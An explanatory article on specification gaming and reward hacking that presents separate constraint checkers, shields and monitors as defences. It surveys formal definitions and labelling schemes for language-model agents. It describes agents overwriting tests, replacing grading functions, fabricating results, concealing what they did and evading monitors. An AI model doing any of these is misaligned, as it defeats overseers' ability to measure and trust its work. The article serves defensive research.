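# Separate constraint checkers as a defence against specification gaming

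## Optimisers, simulators and constraint checkers

A constraint checker is a program that tests the actions or results of an automated search against stated rules, and blocks, rejects or penalises any that break the rules. The search, or optimiser, may be reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), evolutionary search (copying and mutating the best candidates so far), tree search (branching out from promising candidates), or a language-model agent trying to raise a score. All of these keep what scores well. They often run in a simulator, a program that stands in for the physical world, because a simulated trial uses few resources and damages nothing.

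An exploit is a behaviour or design that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulator or the score. Finding one is called specification gaming, because the optimiser meets the specification in a way the designers did not intend. The specification is everything they wrote down (the objective, the simulator's rules, the constraints). When the gain is a reward or a grader's score, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of simulated agents. After the seekers learned to climb over walls using ramps, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the game.

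### A robot, a box and a wall

In a smaller, invented example, a simulated robot stands in a room with a box. A thin partition with a doorway at one end divides the room, and a shelf unit with an open back stands against the far side of the partition. The designers want the robot to carry the box through the doorway and lift it onto the shelf.

The simulation runs in steps. At each step, the robot receives an observation, such as the positions of the box and the robot's joints, and chooses an action, such as pushing or moving forward. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a number called the reward. Here the designers set the reward to 1 at the step when the box comes to rest on the shelf, and to 0 at every other step. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the total reward. A trajectory is the full record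 of one attempt, with every state and action in order; "trace", "run" and "episode" mean much the same.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the standard formula for the total, known as the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a single reward of 1 at step T, the return is γ to the power T. If γ is 0.99 and the trip through the doorway takes 200 steps, the return is about 0.13. A 40-step route would earn about 0.67.

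The robot can push the box through the partition because the simulator treats contact between solid bodies as a kind of spring. When two bodies overlap, the spring pushes them apart, but a robot that pushes harder than the spring can force the box into the partition. Once the middle of the box has passed the middle of the partition, the spring pushes the box out on the far side, onto the shelf. The reward does not distinguish this route from a legitimate one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that, to the agent, a bug in the reward function is "simply how the environment works", so exploiting it is a strategy like any other.

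The designers respond by adding a checker, a second program that takes the logged positions of all solid bodies, computes how deeply any two overlap at each step, and rejects the run if the overlap ever exceeds two millimetres. It contains nothing about shelves or rewards.

### What the simulator permits, the checker accepts and the designers intend

Consider only the runs that earn the reward, since a robot that drops the box halfway has failed without gaming anything. Call P the set of such runs that the simulator permits. The accept set, A, contains every run the checker would let through. The set I contains the runs the designers intend. For the box, the three come apart like this:

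| How the box gets onto the shelf | In P (permitted) | In A (accepted) | In I (intended) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot carries it cleanly through the doorway | yes | yes | yes | correct accept |
| The robot presses it slowly through the partition | yes | no | no | correct reject |
| The robot shoves it through the partition within one time step | yes | yes | no | false accept |
| The robot tips the shelf over and slides the box onto it | yes | yes | no | false accept |
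| The robot carries it through the doorway and knocks the frame | yes | no | yes | false reject |

A false accept is an exploit that the checker lets through: a run in both P and A but outside I. A false reject is a legitimate solution that the checker refuses, in P and I but outside A. (Some intended runs may also lie outside P, if the simulator forbids something a real robot could do. No checker can bring those back.)

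The one-step shove works only if the box moves fast enough to clear the partition between two time steps. If the box is 20 centimetres deep, the partition is 2 centimetres thick and the time step is a twentieth of a second, the box has to travel 22 centimetres in one step, or 4.4 metres a second. Above that speed, and with the right timing, the log shows the box in front of the partition at one step and behind it at the next. The box and partition don't overlap at any logged position, so the checker finds no overlap and the simulator's spring never acts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case of this flaw in which simulated soft robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, because the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. With long steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.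 The upward force that corrected the error added energy, and the robots drifted across the floor by vibrating.

A designer who thinks of the shove can repair the checker by testing the whole space the box sweeps through between steps. The run with the tipped shelf breaks no physical law, however, and no test for overlap, however exact, will exclude it. The designers would need to anticipate the tipping and add a constraint that the shelf stays upright.

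The checker rejects a legitimate run in which the box bumps the door frame, because the box sinks three millimetres into the frame and the limit is two. Under spring-like contact, touching bodies always overlap a little, so a limit of zero would reject every run, even one in which the box only rests on the shelf. Raising the limit to five millimetres would allow the legitimate run, but it would also let the optimiser exploit overlaps of up to five millimetres. The vibrating robots suggest that even shallow overlaps can be useful to an optimiser.

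Alshiekh and colleagues treat a specification as a set of allowed traces, and a list of properties as the intersection of the sets that each property allows. Adding a constraint to the list can therefore only shrink the set of accepted traces, which may remove false accepts but may also create false rejects. Loosening a constraint has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of error at once, designers have to replace a constraint with one that follows their intention more closely.

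That is hard because nobody has written I down. If the designers had a program that could decide what belongs to I, they could use it as the checker and have no mismatches. This is nearly possible in very small worlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built simple test environments in which a performance function, hidden from the agent, measures the intended behaviour separately from the reward. Elsewhere, designers often discover what they intended by seeing a result they object to. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts to a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick over to raise its bottom face when the task was to stack it. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

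The same rejection can even be right for one team and wrong for another. Training environments for simulated walking robots commonly end a trial when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computation and makes learning more stable. Dharna and colleagues report that when one team removed this rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. That team wanted to find as many different gaits as it could, so the height rule had been producing false rejects. For a team that wanted a robot to walk on its feet, those rejections would have been correct.

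### Where a checker can stand

A checker that acts before the robot does is usually called a shield. It sits between agent and environment and forbids or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. The other lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a different action only when the chosen one would break the specification. For the box, a shield might forbid any push towards the partition while the two are touching. But once the box is flying at five metres a second, no action will stop it, so the shield has to forbid the swing that comes before. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. A shield therefore needs at least a coarse model of what actions lead to.

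Designers can also run the checker after the result is finished, so that it reads the whole trajectory and voids the reward if it finds an overlap. A checker used this way needs no predictions, but it can't prevent violations, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be with a real robot. Checking afterwards is the natural choice for designs, as opposed to behaviour, because there is no sequence of actions to interrupt. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model proposed arrangements of solar panels, and the scoring program gave zero to any design that left its bounding box and heavily penalised panels with no connection to the ground. In programming and mathematics, a program that decides whether a submitted answer is correct is called a verifier, and its verdict often serves as the reward.

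The remaining position for a checker is after an episode has been scored but before the learning algorithm updates the policy. Here the checker can subtract a penalty from the reward or drop the episode from the training data. For a reinforcement learner, the penalty has much the same effect as voiding a finished run's reward, while dropping the episode neither encourages nor discourages what the agent did.

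The inspector at this point is often a monitor, which is a person, program or model that examines the record of a run for signs of an exploit and need not block anything. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies monitors on tasks that include a coding exercise in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, could overwrite the tests that graded it. The paper warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behaviour. The box shows how this might happen without the robot intending to evade the monitor. If every logged overlap reduces the reward, pressing slowly through the partition is no longer worthwhile but shoving fast still is, so the policy shifts towards the shove.

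### What "separate" means

In the simplest sense, a checker is separate if the optimiser cannot edit it or choose its inputs. The overlap program is separate if it runs on files that the robot's policy cannot write to and reads positions from the simulator rather than from the robot's own report.

Both halves of the condition have failed in practice. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scored candidate programs in some experiments by comparing their output with target files. Lehman and colleagues report that one candidate deleted the target files, after which the test gave every candidate a perfect score. The scoring code was intact, but the optimiser could reach the files it depended on. The other half failed in an experiment cited by Krakovna and colleagues, where human evaluators judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent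 learned to hover between the camera and the object. It had access only to the image the evaluators relied on, not to their judgement.

A checker can be unsound even if the system it checks cannot alter it or choose its inputs. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying digital organisms, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms could not alter the test or choose its inputs, but the inputs were the same every time, and organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared.

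### Where the terms come from

Researchers observed specification gaming long before they settled on a name for it. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts from digital evolution, chosen from 90 submissions. In one, from work published in 1994, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed over the ground. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Researchers had mostly treated such episodes as bugs to fix, and shared them by word of mouth.

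In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems in AI safety. They used the term for cases where an objective function has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts off its own vision. Their tentative remedies included two that anticipate the separate checker: isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, and building systems from parts with different objectives that check one another.

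The term "specification gaming" became popular with the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues, who had by then collected around 60 examples. They defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they counted the training environment as part of the specification. By this definition, the box that passes through the partition is a case of specification gaming even though its reward function has no flaw. The flaw was in an assumption about the simulator's physics, which Krakovna and colleagues call a failure of abstraction. Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman and Krakovna, now treat the two names as synonyms. They still sort their cases by whether the flaw lies in the reward or in the environment, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

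## How reward hacking and specification gaming are defined and classified

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming in terms of an intended outcome that nobody has written down. To handle this, theorists assume a second reward function, the true reward, which scores every behaviour as the designers would if they could examine it. They treat the reward that the optimiser receives as a proxy for the true reward. The true reward is unknown in practice, but assuming it exists lets theorists state exactly what it means for an optimiser to go wrong.

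### Two rewards that disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offered what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. To establish when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse, they asked whether any change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They assumed nothing about the path training takes, because deep reinforcement learning is erratic and often stops short of the best policy.

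Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward function 1, which is its average return over many attempts. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable on it.

For the robot with the box, let the true reward be 1 when the box comes to rest on the shelf after passing through the doorway, and 0 otherwise. (The state then has to include a record of the route, because these reward functions depend only on the current state and action.) With the same route lengths as before, three policies have these returns:

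| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Carry the box through the doorway | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Press the box through the partition | 0.67 | 0 |

Switching from the doorway to the partition raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the two rewards are hackable on this set of policies. Switching from standing still to the partition does not show hackability, because the definition requires the true return to fall and here it stays at 0. Without the partition policy, the other two have the same order under both rewards, so the rewards are unhackable.

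A proxy can omit much of what the owner values and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy can also ignore some differences in value between rooms and remain unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it gives more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

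### Why almost every pair is hackable

These examples are safe only if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the robot cleans each with probability 0.5. Its average proxy return is 1.5 and its average true return is 2.25. Changing the probabilities to 0.8 for the attic and 0.3 for the kitchen raises the proxy return to 1.6 but lowers the true return to 2.15. The proxy is therefore hackable once the robot can act at random, although it was unhackable on the eight deterministic policies.

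Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their theorem covers stochastic policies, under which the agent picks actions at random with probabilities that depend on the current state. If two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all such policies, then either at least one is trivial, meaning every policy earns the same return under it, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable, but it makes no other assumptions about how actions lead from one state to the next.

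The cause is that a return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. To get the return, multiply the reward for each state and action by its visit count and add up the results:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are the probabilities of cleaning each room, so each policy is a point in a cube with those three probabilities as its coordinates. Points with the same proxy return lie on a flat surface, and so do points with the same true return. If the two surfaces through a point cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. Stochastic policies fill the whole cube, so some always lie in that wedge, as the policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 did. There is no wedge only if the surfaces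 coincide and the returns rise in the same direction. Because both returns are linear, they then rank all policies alike. The same argument holds in larger environments, where the cube becomes a solid region with more dimensions.

Deterministic policies are only isolated points in this region, the corners of the cube, and the wedge may contain none of them. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts, and any reward function, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. They gradually change the given reward function into its negative. At some point two policies must swap ranks, and just before they do, their returns are equal. The reward function at that point ties two policies without reversing the order of any pair. This proves only that a safe proxy exists,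 and the one a designer chooses may not be safe.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Two such sets are the policies whose return is within a small margin of the best and the policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only one of these sets in order to exclude policies that training is unlikely to produce.

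### What a checker changes

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise rewards must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. A shield limits the policies. If it blocks every push that would drive the box into the partition, it removes the policies that use the partition. The robot can still mix its remaining actions at random, so the theorem also applies to this smaller environment, but the two rewards may be equivalent there. If the doorway is the only route left, the proxy and true returns agree for every policy, so no optimiser can raise one while lowering the other.

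A checker that voids the reward of finished runs has the same effect by correcting the proxy, without removing any policies. The robot may still press the box through the partition, but the proxy return for doing so is now 0, the same as the true return.

One remaining exploit is enough to make the rewards hackable again. Suppose that tipping the shelf over takes 300 steps and earns 0.05 under the proxy reward and nothing under the true reward. Another policy carries the box through the doorway on one attempt in five and otherwise stands still, which earns about 0.03 under both rewards. Switching from this policy to tipping the shelf raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. But an optimiser that kept improving could still end up using the doorway every time, which earns 0.13.

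Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Hacking cannot occur with an unhackable reward, but it is far from guaranteed with a hackable one. The definition also treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically, so behaviours with a low proxy return and a very high true return count against a proxy even though training would rarely find them. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. For later work, they suggest softer definitions, such as ones that ignore small losses of true return or count how many pairs of policies the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

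### Worse than a reference policy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict, and applies it to only two policies, the best policy under the current proxy and a reference policy. Applied this way, the definition tests whether optimising the proxy leaves the designers worse off than the reference policy would.

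Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a whole definition on a comparison of this kind. They object that an unhackable proxy has to match the true reward up to scaling, which designers can rarely achieve. Designers choose a proxy, they argue, because it follows the true goal over the range of behaviour they have in mind. To capture this, they take a base policy that represents such behaviour, and require the proxy R̃ and the true reward R to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

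r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ · (R − m)/σ ] > 0

Here m̃ and m are the average proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

The correlation requirement excludes functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold for failure, so a mediocre policy has not hacked the reward if it does at least as well as the base policy.

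One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when speeds are higher. But when the researchers optimised for speed, the automated cars blocked a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely, and the true return fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. The true return also dropped below that of the base policy in their four other environments: a pandemic simulator, a simulator of diabetes patients, a small grid world and a language model. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, so that result depends on how closely the larger model matches the true reward.

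Their definition also leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains over the base policy in standard deviations of reward under that policy, and write G̃ for the gain in proxy return and G for the gain in true return. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · (G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1, and the new policy keeps entirely to situations that took up half the base policy's time, in the same proportions as before. Then χ² is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.5. If those situations took up only a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² is 4 and the bound falls to −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy visits at least occasionally. A base policy that always uses the doorway never pushes the box into the partition,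 so the guarantee doesn't cover the partition route. Keeping a policy close to known behaviour therefore constrains it without requiring a list of exploits, but it also discourages good unfamiliar solutions.

Laidlaw and colleagues are more sceptical of explicit constraints, which they think only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. The rule about the upright shelf supports their view, but the limit on overlap is much easier to write than a full description of what the designers want.

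Their own definition has a soft spot as well, because its verdict depends on the base policy. If a hand-written controller gets the box through the doorway on half its attempts, its true return is about 0.07, and the partition route, at 0, counts as reward hacking. If the base policy is an untrained robot that never moves the box, its true return is also 0 and the partition route is no worse. (Strictly, the correlation is then undefined, because neither reward ever varies.)

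### Objective, environment or reward mechanism

Both definitions compare returns, so neither identifies where the flaw lies. Dharna and colleagues classify exploits by their target. An agent games the objective if it keeps to the intended mechanics of its environment but scores well on an imprecise proxy. In a benchmark of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units could regenerate their shields, so the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and then damaged them again. The game itself was working as intended. An agent exploits the environment if a flaw or omission in the environment lets it achieve the objective by unintended means, even though the objective may describe the desired outcome well enough. The partition that gives way is an example of this second kind of exploit.

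A second case from the same benchmark is harder to classify. In early experiments without the reward for damage, returns rose, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over, and it was fairly good at fighting.

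Dharna and colleagues count this as exploiting the environment, because the benchmark's developers fixed it by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. They add that if the developers had instead penalised agents whenever the built-in AI took over, the same behaviour would count as gaming the objective. They also classify an exploit from the hide-and-seek experiments by how it was fixed. Before the play area had a boundary, the hiders won by grabbing a wall and running away behind it for ever. The researchers fenced in the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues count this exploit as one of the environment too, because the fix changed the environment as well as the reward.

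Under this classification, an exploit's label depends as much on how the developers fix it as on what the agents did. The StarCraft agents' behaviour was the same whichever fix the developers chose. The developers could also have used a separate checker to void every battle in which a unit crossed the boundary, and it is unclear which label would then apply. The formal definitions don't settle whether the behaviour was hacking either. If the true reward is only for winning, handing control to a competent game AI may not reduce it, and doing so counts as hacking only if the true reward depends on the trained agents doing the fighting.

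The agent can also attack the mechanism that computes the reward: the sensors, the memory that holds the score, or the grading program. Researchers call this reward tampering. GenProg, for example, deleted its target files. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider its boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state included the effects of tampering.

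This classification by target is fuzzy, but it is the most useful one for someone building a checker because each target suggests a different defence. Designers can deal with a flaw in the environment by constraining states, as the limit on overlap does. For a flaw in the objective, they need a better reward or a constraint on outcomes, such as a cap on how often damage to the same shield can count. They need isolation and file permissions to guard against tampering. A case that fits two categories does little harm, since designers can repair it in either place or both. The ambiguity is more serious for labelling data, because two people who watch a recording of the StarCraft agents before anyone has repaired the flaw could reasonably give it different labels.

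### Labels for the records of language-model agents

Developers of detectors need labels that an annotator can apply from the record alone. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets of language-model behaviour, with 92,761 rows in all, and sorted the behaviours into six categories:

| Category | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output style gaming | exploits surface features that raise a score | pads a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words |
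| Sycophancy | agrees with the user regardless of the facts | endorses a user's mistaken opinion |
| Evaluation gaming | passes an automated check without a genuine solution | stores the expected answers for known inputs |
| Environment exploitation | manipulates the infrastructure of the evaluation | changes a test's time limit when the code is too slow |
| Reward tampering | modifies the code that computes the reward | replaces a verification function with one that always passes |
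| Deception | conceals what it did or how it got a result | reads the answer to a word puzzle from a file, then invents plausible guesses |

The categories describe the type and target of a behaviour, and Quan and colleagues warn against reading them as a scale of severity. They assigned the categories by converting each dataset's existing labels. For example, "hardcoded solution" in one dataset became evaluation gaming, and "sabotage" became deception.

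Some of the categories are hard to separate. Modifying a test is evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests is environment exploitation, and overwriting the grading function is reward tampering. Editing a single file could therefore fall under any of the three, depending on what the file does. The word-puzzle example fits two categories, because extracting an answer key is listed under evaluation gaming and the invented guesses are deception. Allowing several labels for each record would lose less information.

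"Environment" also has a narrower meaning here than it does for Dharna and colleagues. It refers to the setup around a test, such as time limits and files, and doesn't include simulated physics. At most 43 of the 5,021 items on which Quan and colleagues tested detectors fall into this category, so a good overall score on RH-Detect is weak evidence that a detector can catch exploits of the environment.

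*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, a collection of 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research, and counts a record as reward hacking if the agent got its reward by subverting the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. Using a pretrained model, or spending less computing power on the real task, is legitimate. A verifier computes the reward from the final state of the files. If two agents each submit a classifier with a measured accuracy of 95 per cent, but one trained it on the permitted data and the other also used the test set, both get the same reward. A checker given only the score can't distinguish them, because only the record of the commands reveals the difference.

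Li and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of hack:

- fabricating results
- hijacking the grader
- using held-out data that should have stayed out of training
- omitting unfavourable results
- substituting easier data or an easier model
- skipping the work
- exploiting known properties of the test distribution
- exploiting what the scoring function happens to measure

In an example of the last kind, an agent whose task was to speed up a language model made it return dummy tokens during the benchmark, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

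These categories suit labelling better than a split by target does, because they name acts that an annotator can point to. HackBench labels individual commands, and its median record has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, so Li and colleagues had a language model insert hacks of the listed kinds into 128 otherwise unmodified records, and added 41 records with natural hacks. Two other models audited the insertions, and people resolved the models' disagreements. The labels for the inserted commands are therefore unusually reliable. However, three quarters of the records contain only hacks of kinds already on the list, and the exploits that matter most for a checker may be missing from it.

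### Accidents and honest failures

The box robot does not know that it is cheating, and neither formal definition requires it to. The question of intent comes up more often with language models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games and automatically flagged any agent that used them. In one version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, a bug lets the player put a larger disk on top of a smaller one. A model that reads the source code and exploits this bug has hacked the game, but a weaker model might make the same illegal move because it has lost track of the rules. Similarly, what Roth and colleagues call curiosity might lead a model to open a file that contains the solution.

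They doubt that accidents explain most of what they saw. Some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Where such reasoning exists, it is good evidence that the hack was deliberate. Repetition is weaker evidence, since a model could find a trick by accident and then keep using it deliberately. Across twelve models, the average rate of hacking was 34.8 per cent for the planted bugs and 12.7 per cent for the hidden solutions. Accidental illegal moves could explain part of that gap, although the bugs may just have been easier to find.

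A checker doesn't need to determine whether a model intended to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and an accidental hack that gets through can become a regular part of the policy's behaviour. Intent does matter to anyone who uses labelled records to judge whether a model is inclined to cheat. Such a dataset needs to record the act separately from the evidence of intent. Quan and colleagues partly do this with a field that distinguishes hacks that arose without an explicit instruction from those that someone deliberately elicited.

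Honest failure is easy to recognise when the score is low. A trained robot that keeps dropping the box earns neither proxy reward nor true reward. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this is not evidence of hackability, because both returns have fallen. Read literally, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would count it as reward hacking, because a policy trained on the proxy now earns less true reward than the base policy. It seems sensible to also require that the proxy return has risen.

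A failure that scores well is harder to classify. Suppose a language model writes a sorting program in good faith, but the program fails on lists with repeated entries and the tests contain no such list. A verifier that passes the program makes a false accept, and training on that reward will reinforce the fault. By Li and colleagues' definition, though, this is not a hack, because the model was trying to do the task and did not subvert the measurement. If a team labelled the record as a hack and trained a detector on it, the detector would flag ordinary bugs.

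## Why optimisation finds the flaws in a simulator

A faulty sorting program that passes its tests has passed by luck. This is rare in any one attempt, but an optimiser makes thousands or millions of attempts and keeps those with the highest scores. It keeps a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the simulator just as readily as a good one, so no part of the process has to look for flaws.

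### Selecting for the score selects for error

Write the simulated score of a candidate as

U = V + X

Here X is the error and V is the true value, the score the candidate would earn if the simulator and objective were exactly what the designers wanted. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this sum to study language models trained on an imperfect reward, but the algebra is the same wherever the error comes from.

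Suppose 1,000 candidates are all equally good, with V = 0, and their errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate picked at random has an expected error of zero, so the simulator looks unbiased. But the candidate with the highest score is the one with the largest error, which is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the designers see a clear winner even though all the candidates are equally good. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million.

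Usually some candidates really are better than others. Suppose V and X are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 points above the average. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that lead on average. The winner has a true value of about 2.3, well above average but short of the 3.2 that the best candidate has. For normal distributions in general, the share of the lead that comes from error is

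σ_X² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of value and error. If errors vary a third as much as true values do, a tenth of the lead is error. If they vary three times as much, nine tenths of it is. The share therefore rises late in a search, when the remaining candidates are all about equally good and σ_V has become small.

### When a few errors are enormous

When errors are normally distributed, searching harder still finds better candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million raises the winner's true value from about 2.3 to 3.4, and raises its error by the same amount. Kwa and colleagues show that this benefit depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

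Suppose that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1, while true values follow a standard normal distribution. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is typically about 38 and the largest true value only about 3.2. The candidate with the largest error usually wins, and because errors are independent of true values, its true value is close to average. Kwa and colleagues prove that with errors like these, as the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average of all candidates. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

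Heavy tails also weaken the common safeguard of penalising a language model in training for departing from its original behaviour. Developers often measure this departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. In the heavy-tailed example above, one error in 100 million exceeds 10,000. A policy that produces such an error five times in 10,000, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 5 points at a divergence of only about 0.005. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by only about 0.1.

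Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two reward models (networks trained to grade text) and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about those graders, but it is much weaker evidence about physics simulators, where a bug that creates energy from nothing could produce a few enormous errors among many small ones. Limiting the reward rules out heavy tails but doesn't remove the problem. The box robot can earn at most 1, and it still scores best by going through the partition.

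The assumption that error and true value are independent also matters, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. The box can't go through both the doorway and the partition on the same trip, so a robot that exploits the simulator's error gives up the true reward. When more error means less true value, optimisation can reduce true value even if the tails are light.

### Why learning is stronger than one round of selection

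A single round of selection can only find errors that its candidates happen to contain. Learning tries variations on the candidates that scored well, so errors can accumulate. If a search draws 10,000 candidates at random, with value and error varying equally as before, the winner's error is about 2.7. If it instead runs ten rounds of 1,000 trials, and each candidate changes the previous winner's value and error by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 1, each round adds about 2.3 to the error, for a final error of about 23.

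The true value grows just as fast in this example, which is optimistic because most real tasks have a ceiling. Once the robot finds the fastest way through the doorway, its true return can't rise further, so any higher score must come from error.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions, with a similar effect. A robot that moves at random might force the box through the partition once in 5,000 attempts, and a designer who watches a few hundred random runs will probably miss it. But that attempt earns a reward when nearly all the others earn nothing, so the learning algorithm makes its actions more likely. If each update doubled the frequency of the exploit, twelve updates would take it from one attempt in 5,000 to about four in five.

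### Hand-written physics

The hide-and-seek experiments show how much searching it can take to reach a flaw. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three agents into a simulated arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps, and during the first 40 per cent the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. The reward included no term for boxes or ramps.

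Accounts differ on how often hiders ran away for ever in the early version without boundaries. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, a trade site that summarised the researchers' own post, says this was rare. To stop it, the researchers added outer walls and a penalty, which in the published version was 10 points for straying outside an 18-metre square. The hiders could then exploit the walls by pushing ramps out through them. According to Packt Hub, seekers also found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

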